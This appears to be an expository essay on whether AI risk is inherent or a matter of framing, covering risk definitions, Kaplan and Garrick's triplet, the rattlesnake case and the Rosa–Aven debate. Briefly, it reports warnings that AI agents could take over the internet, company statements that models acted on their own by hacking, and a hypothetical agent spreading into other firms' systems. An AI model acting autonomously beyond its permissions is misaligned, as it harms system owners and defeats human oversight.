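# Whether AI risk exists independently of how it is framed, and what "inherent risk" would require

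## What risk, hazard and inherent risk mean

Risk, in the broadest sense, is the possibility of loss when nobody knows whether the loss will come. Engineers, auditors and philosophers have each sharpened the word for their own work, and people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from all of them. Two opposed claims recur in that argument. Some people hold that AI is inherently risky, meaning that the danger belongs to the technology whatever anyone thinks about it. Others hold that AI risk is only a matter of framing. A frame, in the sense that matters here, is the set of choices behind a risk statement: which outcomes it lists, what its probabilities rest on, and what it measures losses against. If the framing view is right, a change in those choices changes the risk. (Psychologists use "framing effect" for something narrower, a shift in judgement that wording alone produces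 while the content stays the same.)

Claims that AI is inherently dangerous are easy to find in public debate. The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) concludes that AI is "definitely dangerous" and that governments should try to regulate it, though it predicts that the attempt will fail. The claim that AI risk depends on framing resembles an older, more general claim in risk theory. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) says that "risk is relative to the observer" and denies that any "absolute risk" lies behind what observers perceive. It discusses rattlesnakes and nuclear reactors rather than AI, but its argument, if correct, would also apply to AI.

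The dispute matters because people are making decisions based on it. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wanted the industry to work more slowly. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If the risk is inherent, safeguards can reduce it only to a limited extent, and a government judging Amodei's proposal should seriously consider whether AI companies should build less, or later. If the risk is only a framing, the government should first ask whose framing it is. Veiga quotes Anthropic as saying that risks will rise with capability "unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer," which fits neither claim well. A risk that depends on what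 defenders do is not fixed by the technology alone, but it is also more than a framing, because defenders who patch a server change the system and not just how the risk is described.

### Five meanings and two official definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from "risk" having several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five that are widely used across disciplines. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives AI examples of four of them, using figures that are only illustrative.

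| Meaning of "risk" | General example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer, for smokers | An existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI systems |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking | Too little testing of generative AI |
| The probability of such an event | About 50% that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life | About 5% that a language model answers a query wrongly |
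| The expectation value: probability times severity | The expected number of deaths from a possible accident | 1% chance of wrong medical advice × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | A bet on dice known to be fair | (none given) |

The sentence "AI is a risk" means something different in each row. Where "risk" means a cause, the sentence is true if AI could bring about some unwanted event, which few parties to the debate would deny. Where it means a probability or an expectation value, the sentence is incomplete without a number and its source. The number can also depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Kasirzadeh's $5,000, for instance, holds only if every piece of wrong advice costs as much as an average liability claim, but many mistakes would presumably lead to no claim.

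In ordinary speech, people tend to use "risk" to describe the world rather than what an observer knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. This usage helps explain why "inherently risky" sounds natural to most people and "only a framing" sounds evasive. The same entry cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how non-specialists use the word.

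Specialists have not agreed either. O'Reilly's *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a talk in which Kaplan recalled the first committee that the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, set up to define "risk". It worked for four years, gave up, and recommended that each author define the word in his own way and explain it clearly. Two official definitions now circulate widely:

- ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in the notes that the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces, the effect may be positive as well as negative.
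- The Society's later expert group, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, offers seven definitions, of which the one most relevant to harm is uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something that humans value.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that the ISO wording suits an organisation monitoring its own objectives better than a society worried about harm to third parties, and that many experts dislike counting unexpected good outcomes as risk. They prefer the product-safety definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

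The glossary's most useful distinction is between the concept of risk and its measures. It lists probability-and-severity pairs, expected losses and several other metrics, and Aven and colleagues add that none of them is "risk itself". Here, "risk" therefore means the possibility of loss under uncertainty. Saying how much risk there is also requires naming the measure.

### The triplet, and hazard against risk

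The most influential way of writing a risk down in full comes from Kaplan and Garrick. An analyst, they argue, has three questions to answer about a course of action. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer fills one place in a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes the i-th scenario, pᵢ is its probability, and xᵢ measures the damage it does. Each scenario is a category of events. For example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The analyst should define the categories so that they don't overlap. The damage need not be a single number, since an accident can both kill people and destroy property. The list includes only the scenarios the analyst has thought of, although Kaplan and Garrick allow an "other" entry for the rest.

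The triplet also makes it possible to separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm, considered before anyone asks how likely it is to do harm. Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean as their example. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The water is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in the vessel, which they class as a safeguard. They sum this up in a symbolic equation:

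risk = hazard / safeguards

The formula shows that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never bring it to zero while the hazard remains. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk from it than one who does not. The formula is not meant for calculation, because neither of its quantities has a unit.

In a footnote they give hazard a formal definition as well, by striking the probabilities out of the triplets:

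H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}

The footnote's definition of "hazard" does not quite match the ocean example. The ocean "simply exists as a source", in their phrase, before anyone lists scenarios. The set H contains a list of scenarios and a measure of damage, both of which an analyst had to choose. So "hazard" can refer to a thing in the world or to an entry in an analysis, and the claim that AI is plainly a hazard is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which.

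In AI, people usually mistake a hazard for a risk when they treat the test scores that AI companies publish, such as how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, as measures of danger. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks. A capability score describes the hazard, so it belongs among the inputs of a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. To get from one to the other, analysts need to consider who might misuse the AI, which targets they might pick, and the steps that lead from an attempt to an injury.

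### Expected loss and a running example

The commonest way to compress a set of triplets into one number is to multiply each probability by its loss and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

This is the expectation value from the table of five meanings, summed over the whole list. Mathematicians have calculated such values since the seventeenth century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, introduced "risk" into risk analysis as a name for them. Some analysts now accept no other use of the word.

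A small example with invented figures shows what information the number keeps and loses. A firm lets an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, run on its servers for one year. Three things can go wrong, and at most one of them can happen in that year.

| Scenario | Probability in the year | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage: the agent takes the firm's servers down | 0.10 | $1m | $0.1m |
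| Data leak: the agent exposes confidential data | 0.02 | $10m | $0.2m |
| Spread: the agent gets into other firms' systems | 0.001 | $500m | $0.5m |
| **Expected loss** | | | **$0.8m** |

The numbers are made up, but events of this kind have happened. Veiga reports that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both said that some of their models had acted on their own, and that the models Anthropic named had done so by hacking.

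The scenarios exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added. The firm has a 0.121 chance of an incident and a 0.879 chance of none. Most likely it loses nothing; otherwise it loses $1m, $10m or $500m, never exactly the expected loss of $0.8m. The expected loss also doesn't show which scenario contributes most to it. Spread accounts for less than 1% of the probability of an incident but five eighths of the expected loss.

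Kaplan and Garrick objected to the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" for this reason. A second agent whose only possible harm is a $1m outage, with a probability of 0.8, has the same expected loss as the first agent, $0.8m. Few managers would be indifferent between the two, since the second will probably cost them $1m, while the first will probably cost them nothing but could cost $500m. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to show the whole distribution, as a curve that gives the probability of losing at least a given amount. The first agent's curve has three steps: a probability of 0.121 of losing $1m or more, 0.021 of losing $10m or more, and 0.001 of losing $500m. The second agent's curve has a single step, 0.8 at $1m.

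Expected loss is still a reasonable measure in some settings. Aven and colleagues consider it informative for large populations, and an insurer covering thousands of such firms could plan around $0.8m per firm, provided that the firms did not all have bad years at the same time. It is much less informative for a single firm in a single year.

### Three senses of "inherent"

"Inherent" has at least as many established meanings as "risk", and a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

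Auditors routinely use the phrase "inherent risk". *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, defines it as how susceptible a statement in a company's accounts is to a material error or fraud "before consideration of any related controls". The chance that the company's own controls miss the misstatement is called control risk. For example, Journal of Accountancy explains that keeping cash in the bank and accounting for it daily can lower the overall risk of a misstatement, but that the auditor must leave both out when assessing inherent risk. In the running example, the inherent risk would be the probability of a data leak without the firm's access controls. That figure is legitimate and often useful, but someone has to construct it by deciding what counts as a control. If a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, the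 audited figure for "inherent AI risk" would depend heavily on whether the training is treated as a control on the product or as part of the product.

Safety engineers use the term "inherent safety" for measures that address the hazard itself. If a factory process uses flammable materials, the inherently safe option is to replace them with materials that do not burn. Fire extinguishers and the removal of ignition sources are secondary prevention, which lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place. Engineers prefer to remove the hazard because unforeseen events can still set it off if it remains. The idea took shape after a major explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974, when Trevor Kletz asked why plants needed to hold such large quantities of dangerous material. He published the argument as "What you don't have, can't leak". In the running example, a firm follows Kletz's advice on spread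 if it gives its agent no connection to any outside system, but not if it keeps the connection and installs a monitor.

Even here, "inherent" is relative to circumstances. Hendershot, in *A New Spin on Safety*, calls the hazards of many materials intrinsic, but says that the way to avoid them is to change the material or its conditions of use. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) goes further, and calls a technology inherently safer only in comparison with another, for named hazards, in a named place and for a named population. The same technology may be safer on one hazard and worse on a different one. By that definition, an engineer who called AI "inherently unsafe" would have to say what they were comparing it with.

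Philosophers mean something stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, explains that an intrinsic property is one a thing has only in virtue of how that thing itself is. Mass is intrinsic and weight is not, since weight depends on how the thing interacts with its surroundings. Under Lewis's test, any perfect duplicate of a thing must share its intrinsic properties, wherever the duplicate is. Suppose one copy of the firm's agent runs on the firm's servers and an identical copy runs on a sealed machine with no data and no network. Only the first can leak the firm's data, so the risk of a leak is not intrinsic to the agent. Some of what contributes to the risk may well be intrinsic, such as the agent's ability to write working attack code, but under Kaplan and Garrick's distinction that ability is part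 of the hazard, not the risk.

An intrinsic property need not be essential, meaning impossible to lose. A block of tin has its mass intrinsically, but has less of it after someone saws off a corner. Similarly, a danger can be intrinsic to today's AI systems without being present in every AI system that anyone could build. A more damaging confusion in this debate is between depending on surroundings and depending on how someone describes them. A man weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, however the person reading the scale frames it. The examples of the rowboat and the liner, and of the two copies of the agent, show that risk varies with circumstances, but they don't show that it is a matter of framing.

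The claim that AI is inherently risky therefore needs a definition that none of the three professions supplies. Here, inherent risk means risk that a thing has regardless of how anyone frames it. A defender of the claim can accept that the danger depends on servers, networks and safeguards, and so is not intrinsic in Lewis's sense. But the defender must show that, with all those facts held fixed, the risk stays the same when someone else draws up the list of outcomes, bases the probabilities on something else or measures the losses from a different starting point.

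## The argument that risk depends on a frame

Kaplan and Garrick doubted that risk could be independent of the person judging it, and they explained why with an incident involving a snake.

### The rattlesnake in the mailbox

Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is subjective and depends on who is looking. They describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether it was a risk to put his hand in, he would have said "Of course not," but people who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick also object to the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that there is also an "absolute" risk. They say that when people try to pin down absolute risk, it "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk."

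The onlookers' verdict seems absolute only because they know more than the man does, but they may be missing something too. If the snake had died overnight, a third person who had just checked the box would correct them, and a fourth might know something that the third did not. Each verdict still belongs to someone and depends on what that person knows.

Kaplan and Garrick add that this is reminiscent of Einstein's theory of the relativity of space and time, in which two observers in relative motion can measure different lengths for the same rod without either being wrong. The comparison is only partly apt. Einstein's observers would still measure different lengths if they shared all their information, because the difference comes from their motion, whereas the man and the onlookers would agree as soon as he looked in the box. Einstein's theory also contains quantities that are the same for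 all observers, and the fifth check is whether risk has any such quantities.

### The argument in seven steps

The remark about absolute risk is more of a challenge than an argument. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A risk statement fixes a list of outcomes, a probability for each of them, and a measure of loss.
2. People can fix each of these in several ways, and no fact about the world settles which way is correct.
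3. The choice changes the amount of risk.
4. So the amount of risk is relative to a frame.
5. An amount that did not depend on any frame would need a closed outcome set (a list of outcomes known to leave nothing out) or an absolute reference point (a standpoint or baseline that the world itself singles out, so that nobody has to choose it).
6. Neither is available.
7. So there is no inherent risk.

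This version combines claims from several authors, none of whom states step 5 outright. Step 1 is Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. *The Risk Game*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the fullest defence of steps 2 and 3. Slovic also accepts the conclusion that risk does not exist "out there" and that there is no "real risk", although he holds that the dangers people face are real. The demand for a closed outcome set comes from critics of the WASH-1400 reactor study, who complained, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete. *The Cognitive Status of Risk* (Valverde 1991), a reply to the philosopher Paul Thompson, comes closest to the demand for an absolute reference point. It argues that anyone who believes in "real risk" is committed to exact values that analysts should aim for, and to the possibility of certain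 knowledge.

Several of the premises need more evidence than logic alone can supply, and later sections take them up separately.

| Claim to be tested | Where |
|---|---|
| The relativity belongs to risk itself, and not only to descriptions of it (steps 4 and 7) | First check |
| Nobody can have a closed outcome set (step 6) | Second check |
| No fact about the world settles the probabilities (step 2) | Third check |
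| The world singles out no baseline for loss (steps 2 and 6) | Fourth check |
| Step 5 leaves out no other route to independence, such as agreement among all reasonable frames | Fifth check |

The logic can be examined now, starting with the word "changes" in step 3.

### Five kinds of dependence

The amount of risk can change for at least five reasons, only some of which support the argument. The AI agent from the running example illustrates all five.

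| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The firm's report replaces "a 2% chance of a leak" with "a 98% chance of no leak" |
| Evidence | An engineer discovers an old security hole and raises her estimate of the leak probability |
| Values | A rival firm would welcome the outage that the owner fears |
| Circumstances | The firm cuts the agent's connection to outside systems |
| Model or measure | A manager reports a 0.121 chance of an incident instead of an expected loss of $0.8m |

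A little notation helps to keep these apart. Let A(c, F) be the amount of risk that an analyst gets by applying frame F to a thing in circumstances c. The thing has an inherent amount of risk if

A(c, F) = A(c, F′) for all frames F and F′, with c held fixed.

To refute this, a critic must hold the circumstances still, change the frame, and get a different amount.

Changes in wording can greatly affect decisions without changing the risk. Slovic describes an experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, who asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation. One group read the chances of surviving for various periods, such as 68% for the first year after surgery. The other group read the same figures as chances of dying, such as 32% for that year. The share choosing radiation was 18% in the first group and 44% in the second, and the effect was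 as strong for physicians as for laypeople. Slovic comments that there are often no right or wrong frames, just different ones. That is true of these two descriptions because they give the same probability to the same deaths. The experiment shows that people's reactions are a poor guide to how large a risk is, but it doesn't show that the risk changed.

Risk changes with circumstances, even when the frame stays the same. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) describes a formal vocabulary, the Common Ontology of Values and Risk, in which risk depends partly on outside conditions, such as a snowstorm for someone driving a car. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an AI example in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. If doctors use an untested diagnostic model on many patients, more health and life is at stake than if they use it on one. Two analysts who disagree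 about everything else can still count the patients. Exposure and safeguards are circumstances, and risk can depend on them and still be objective, just as a man's weight is objective even though it changes when he goes to the Moon. A claim that AI carries a 1% risk is incomplete unless it specifies which system, where, and behind what safeguards, but that does not make it subjective.

It is harder to say whether values are part of a risk or part of how it is framed. Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, imagine a man named Paul walking under an unstable ceiling. Paul doesn't want the ceiling to fall on him, so its instability is a risk for him. His enemy Vladimir wants him crushed, so for Vladimir the same instability is an opportunity. On their account, the risk would disappear if Paul stopped caring whether he got hurt, even though the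 ceiling would be just as unstable. They therefore classify risk as a role, which an object has because of its situation and can lose without any physical change. An orange that wins a fruit competition has the role of winner in the same way. Grenier and Barton had earlier classified risk as a disposition, such as the ceiling's instability, that counts as a risk only while somebody minds the outcome.

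On both accounts, the ceiling is not a risk by itself. But the wishes that matter are those of the person underneath, not of whoever describes the scene. Vladimir can agree that the ceiling is a risk for Paul, and presumably that is why he is pleased. So "this is a risk for Paul" can be true no matter who says it.

Value judgements are harder to avoid when an analyst adds up losses across people. Slovic points out that "loss of life expectancy" gives more weight to the death of a young person than to the death of an old one, while a plain count of deaths treats them as equal. Treating them as equal is a value judgement too. The facts about who died do not determine which total to use, so step 2 looks right on this point.

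### Evidence, and two readings of the snake

In the mailbox story, the man and the onlookers are talking about the same box, and they all dislike snakebites. They differ only in what they know. Later in the same paper, Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, but objective because two beings with the same total knowledge must assign the same one. They infer that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically, and they call risk "absolute" and "objective" in that sense. So for them risk depends on evidence but not on personality or taste, which is much less radical than the remark about absolute risk sounds. They also disagree with Slovic, because they would accept step 4 only in this limited sense and would have no reason to go on to step 7.

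The incident seems to have been real. Kaplan and Garrick do not name the man, but the details match an attack on the lawyer Paul Morantz on 10 October 1978. He had just won a $300,000 judgment against Synanon, a drug rehabilitation group that had turned violent. Goffard (2024), in *A cult targeted a crusading L.A. lawyer. The weapon*, reports that Morantz was expecting assassins. He had bought a shotgun, he checked under his car for bombs, and he had warned his neighbours to look out for strangers. He took the object in his mail slot for a package, maybe a scarf, but it was a rattlesnake four and a half feet long. The attackers had removed its rattles so that he wouldn't hear it. Time's *The Snake in the Mailbox*, published soon after the attack, says that a neighbour's tourniquet saved him from almost certain death.

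If Morantz was the man in the example, "Of course not" makes him sound more carefree than he was. He had correctly judged that Synanon might try to kill him, though his list of scenarios included gunmen and bombs, not a snake.

Kaplan and Garrick's conclusion is right about assessments of risk. Morantz had no particular reason to suspect a snake, so a low probability was reasonable for him, while a high one was reasonable for anybody who had watched the attackers. The conclusion is much less convincing about the situation Morantz was in, because the snake bit him whatever he believed. Thompson wanted a notion of real risk for this kind of case, to describe how, in words that Valverde quotes, "we run risks of which we are unaware." Valverde also cites a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. People take a risk when they knowingly choose a course of action, but they can run a risk,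 as Morantz did, without knowing that it exists.

A passage in Kaplan and Garrick's own paper supports this second reading. Just before the rattlesnake example, they describe a driver whose awareness of a hole in the road is a safeguard. By that reasoning, Morantz's ignorance made his risk larger. In the mailbox story, however, the man's ignorance makes the risk nonexistent from his point of view. The two passages are consistent only if "risk" refers to the driver's situation in one and to the man's assessment in the other.

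A defender of Kaplan and Garrick can reasonably reply that a bite is an event, not a risk. They hold that risk involves uncertainty as well as damage. An observer who knew every fact about the snake and the hand might have had no uncertainty left, and would then have foreseen an injury but seen no risk. The bite proves that the hazard did not depend on what Morantz believed. To prove the same about the risk, a realist needs something in the world that made the bite likely without making it certain. The third check considers whether such a thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt to define risk without probabilities. On this "modal" account, an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to the actual one, with the relevant starting conditions held fixed. A man who reached into a box with a live rattlesnake in it would need some luck to escape a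 bite, so the account counts the bite as a risk, as realists want. The entry adds, however, that it is far from clear how to define the distance between possible worlds.

### Models and measures

The strongest support for step 3 comes from cases where the answer changes even though the evidence and circumstances stay the same. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) gives one involving a community power grid. The grid has a 0.10 probability of a moderate blackout, which would leave customers without 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, and a 0.01 probability of a severe one, which would leave them without 1,000 MWh. The operator can afford one of two improvements. Design 1 eliminates the loss from the moderate blackout, and design 2 the loss from the severe one.

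| Option | Expected loss | Probability of losing more than 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.5 MWh | 0.11 |
| Design 1 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.0 MWh | 0.01 |
| Design 2 | 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 MWh | 0.10 |

Design 2 has the lower expected loss, but design 1 has the lower probability of failure. If the operator raised the failure threshold from 10 MWh to above 15 MWh, a moderate blackout would no longer count as a failure, and design 2 would be better on both measures.

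Eisenberg and Alderson would not describe this as two amounts of risk. They call the probability of failure a measure of reliability, and reserve "risk" for measures that combine probabilities with a numerical loss. They don't consider the triplet of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences to be risk yet, because an analyst can interpret the same data from at least four perspectives, of which risk is one. Their definition is narrower than common usage, where "risk" can also mean the probability of an unwanted event. But renaming the columns doesn't solve the operator's problem. Drawing the whole risk curve doesn't solve it either, because the two curves cross: design 1 is less likely to lose 10 MWh or more, and design 2 is less likely to lose 100 MWh or more. Kaplan and Garrick say that two risk curves like these are clearly different, but that neither is readily the bigger.

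Slovic gives a historical example of the same pattern, taken from Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier by accidental deaths per employee. Slovic suggests that a government that needs a certain amount of coal will prefer to measure deaths per ton, while a labour leader may prefer to measure deaths per employee.

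These cases show less than step 4 needs. The two measures of mining deaths are connected by simple arithmetic:

deaths per ton = deaths per employee ÷ tons per employee

If each miner produces far more coal than before, deaths per ton can fall while deaths per employee rise. The government and the labour leader can accept both figures, and each can calculate the other's from the output per miner. Likewise, anyone who has the probabilities and losses can fill in both columns of the grid. The amounts differ because they measure different things. The answer to "how risky is it?" depends on the frame when nobody has said what that means, but once someone has specified the question, the answer no longer depends on who is asking.

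This reply does not answer Slovic's further point that a nuclear engineer's estimate of the probability of an accident comes from a theoretical model that is based on many assumptions and whose inputs depend on judgement. Two engineers who agree on the question and share the same data may still build different models and get different probabilities, and arithmetic cannot convert one into the other. In this case, step 3 seems to hold in full unless the evidence favours one of the models.

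### From a relative amount to no risk at all

Suppose the argument holds through step 4. Step 5 is that independence requires either a closed outcome set or an absolute reference point. But a closed outcome set is not enough to fix an amount of risk. A die roll has only six possible outcomes, yet how much a gambler stands to lose on it depends on the stake and on whether forgone winnings count as a loss. If independence requires both conditions, the critic only has to show that one of them is unavailable, which is easier than step 6 suggests. Step 5 also depends on there being no other way to be independent of a frame, and nothing in the argument so far supports that.

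Valverde's case for step 6 is mainly about knowledge. He asks how analysts could tell how close an estimate is to the real risk, and he calls it unreasonable to posit exact values at all. His question is fair, but it does not show that there is no real risk. The number of grains of sand on a beach does not depend on anyone's guess, even though nobody knows it. The objection to exact values is stronger, though a realist could avoid it by saying that the real risk is a range or is somewhat vague. Valverde himself allows that real risk may serve as an ideal that analysts pursue and perhaps never reach.

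The largest gap is between steps 4 and 7, because the fact that the amount of risk is relative does not imply that no risk exists. The unimproved power grid has an expected loss of 11.5 MWh on one measure and a 0.11 probability of failure on the other, and neither is zero. In the earlier notation, A(c, F) can vary between frames and still be greater than zero in all of them. Step 4 therefore rules out an inherent amount of risk but leaves open whether the grid has some risk in every frame. To close the gap, a critic would have to produce a reasonable frame in which the risk is zero, and a list that simply left out the blackouts would not qualify.

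Some risk researchers accept that amounts of risk are relative but still say that risk is real. Wilson and colleagues hold that risk exists objectively, while descriptions and measurements of it are "inter-subjective at best". Their example is that nobody, whoever does the assessing, can perfectly predict how current AI models will behave, because the models are opaque and non-deterministic. This example is weaker than they suggest, since a model is opaque only to people who lack the tools to understand it, and better tools might make it less so. They take their position from Aven, Renn and Rosa, who have disagreed among themselves about what "risk" refers to, as the first check describes.

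Even if risk depends on a frame, some frames can be better than others. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, accepts that every risk can be described in several ways and that value judgements are always involved, but argues that analysts should keep objectivity as an ideal. Her version of that ideal draws on feminist epistemology, is tied to context, and does not require analysts to be free of values. Kaplan and Garrick's minimum standard is that people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment. By that standard, a man who had seen the snake and still reported no risk would be mistaken rather than using a different frame.

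Slovic denies that there is any real risk, but he does not treat the choice of frame as arbitrary. He calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because whoever picks the definition largely determines which option comes out best. He therefore wants the affected public to take part in the choice. He also considers technical analysis vital for making decisions better informed and more consistent. In the power grid example, people facing a severe blackout could reasonably object to a measure that counts losing 1,000 MWh as no worse than losing 15.

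## First check: does "risk" name a situation or a description of it?

Step 4 of the argument is that the amount of risk is relative to a frame, and step 7 is the conclusion that there is no inherent risk. In both steps, risk is something an analyst produces. If "risk" instead names the situation the analyst is studying, a new frame changes only the description of the risk. Risk researchers argued about this for more than a decade, and three of the main participants eventually endorsed a shared position.

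### A couple under a boulder

The sociologist Eugene Rosa led the realist side. *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (Rosa, 1998) sets out "Reconstructed Realism", a framework that starts from realism but tries to keep the best features of rival approaches. Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something that people value, such as their own lives, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management* (Merkelsen, 2011) describes an example he later used to explain this, in which a couple is underneath a boulder that may or may not fall from its ledge. On Rosa's definition, the couple's predicament is the risk, even if nobody assesses it and neither of them notices the boulder.

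Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, called this a sound foundation for research but incompatible with how people usually talk about risk. If risk is a state of the world, they argued, nobody can say it is high or low, or compare the risks of two options. They instead defined risk as uncertainty about consequences combined with the severity of those consequences, a definition the Society for Risk Analysis later included in its glossary.

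Their objection is only partly right. States of the world can be high or low. For example, one lake can be warmer than another even if nobody measures them. A situation, like a lake, is not itself a quantity, but Rosa could say that the couple's situation has a degree of riskiness as a lake has a temperature. His definition doesn't identify that degree or explain how to find it, so it is incomplete for anyone who needs to know how large a risk is, such as a risk manager. But this doesn't show that risk is something other than a situation.

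Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, replied that a definition which combines what exists with what people know about it contradicts itself. According to Merkelsen, Rosa called the combination a "fatal flaw of logic" and complained that words such as "severity" covertly introduce an observer's judgement. Rosa's own definition refers to human value, so it also involves some judgement. It arguably involves less, because it is a fact about the couple that they value their lives, whereas somebody has to judge how a crushed leg ranks against a death.

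Aven and Renn replied the same year, in a rejoinder that Merkelsen quotes. They said they had combined the two on purpose because "uncertainty must be someone's uncertainty." They meant their definition to link a state of the world to people's uncertainty about how things will turn out. They denied that this made risk assessments arbitrary, and accepted that an outside observer who knows more than the couple could recognise the threat on the couple's behalf.

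### Whose uncertainty?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the grass snake, which has no poison even if a walker is unsure about it, is a good test of both definitions. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the entry, suggests that risk is related to uncertainty partly as truth is related to belief. Gottschalk-Mazouz, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, similarly distinguishes being safe, when nothing bad can happen, from having certainty, which is knowing something for certain. The walker is therefore safe despite being unsure. The man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox was in danger, although he was close to certain.

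Under Aven and Renn's definition, a harmless animal puts the walker at risk of poisoning if her own uncertainty is the one that counts, because she is uncertain about a severe consequence. They can avoid this result by using the uncertainty of a better-informed observer, such as a zoologist. But an observer can also be too well informed, like the one who knew every fact about the rattlesnake and the hand. If the observer could predict that the boulder would fall that afternoon, a couple about to be crushed would be at no risk under the definition. The right observer has to know enough to recognize that the grass snake is harmless but not enough to predict the boulder's fall, and the definition doesn't specify how much knowledge that is.

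Rosa's definition handles the grass snake easily, since poisoning cannot happen. The boulder is harder, because he needs the outcome to be uncertain even if nobody is thinking about it. Merkelsen reports that Rosa does treat uncertainty as a feature of the world. But if physics already determines whether the boulder will fall, the outcome is not uncertain in that sense, and Rosa too would have to say that there is no risk. The third check is whether the world contains any uncertainty of this kind.

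### Risk and danger

Rosa argued that "risk" and "danger" are synonyms, largely because dictionaries define each in terms of the other. Merkelsen objected that the two words differ in meaning and that dictionaries miss much of what words mean, and tested both words in sentences about the couple and the boulder.

| Sentence | With "risk" | With "danger" |
|---|---|---|
| The couple is exposed to a … | Works | Works |
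| There is a … that the boulder will hit the couple | Works | Works, but is less usual |
| The couple takes a … by sitting there | Works | Fails |
| The boulder is … | "Risky" fails | "Dangerous" works |
| The couple … getting hit (as a verb) | Works | Fails |

Merkelsen concludes that "risk" usually involves someone who acts under uncertainty and tries to manage it by estimating probabilities. A bus driver who goes through a red light takes a risk, while his passengers are in danger. He takes this contrast from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a possible harm is a risk for the person whose decision may cause it and a danger for those who have to put up with it. If this is correct, Rosa's definition covers only what people are passively exposed to, although Rosa wanted it to cover voluntary risks too.

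The tests show that "risk" often implies a chooser, but not that it always does, since either word works in the first two rows. Those rows matter most for a public argument about technology, because most people whom an AI system could harm did not decide to build it.

Merkelsen also concedes more to the realists than his conclusion suggests. He says the boulder's danger is real whether or not any human observes it. A realist who has to give up the word "risk" can then make nearly the same claim about danger, as the Irish Times column did when it called AI "definitely dangerous". Switching words doesn't remove the question of likelihood either. A boulder securely bolted to the ledge is as heavy as a loose one, but few people would call it dangerous to the couple. So "danger" in this sense already includes something about how easily the harm could happen, and someone can still ask how much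 danger there is.

### Harms that have not happened

Merkelsen's second criticism applies to both Rosa and his critics. He says they treat the harmful event as part of the world, but only events that have already happened are part of the world. A risk concerns an event that has not happened, and once the boulder lands the risk is over. He concludes that risks are real only in the way that the philosopher John Searle's "institutional facts" are. For example, a banknote has value because people treat it as valuable.

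Solberg and Njå (2012), in *Reflections on the ontological status of risk*, reach a similar conclusion from almost the opposite premise. They hold that possible future states of affairs exist but risk does not. In their view, all claims about risk are subjective because people may or may not interpret those states as involving risk.

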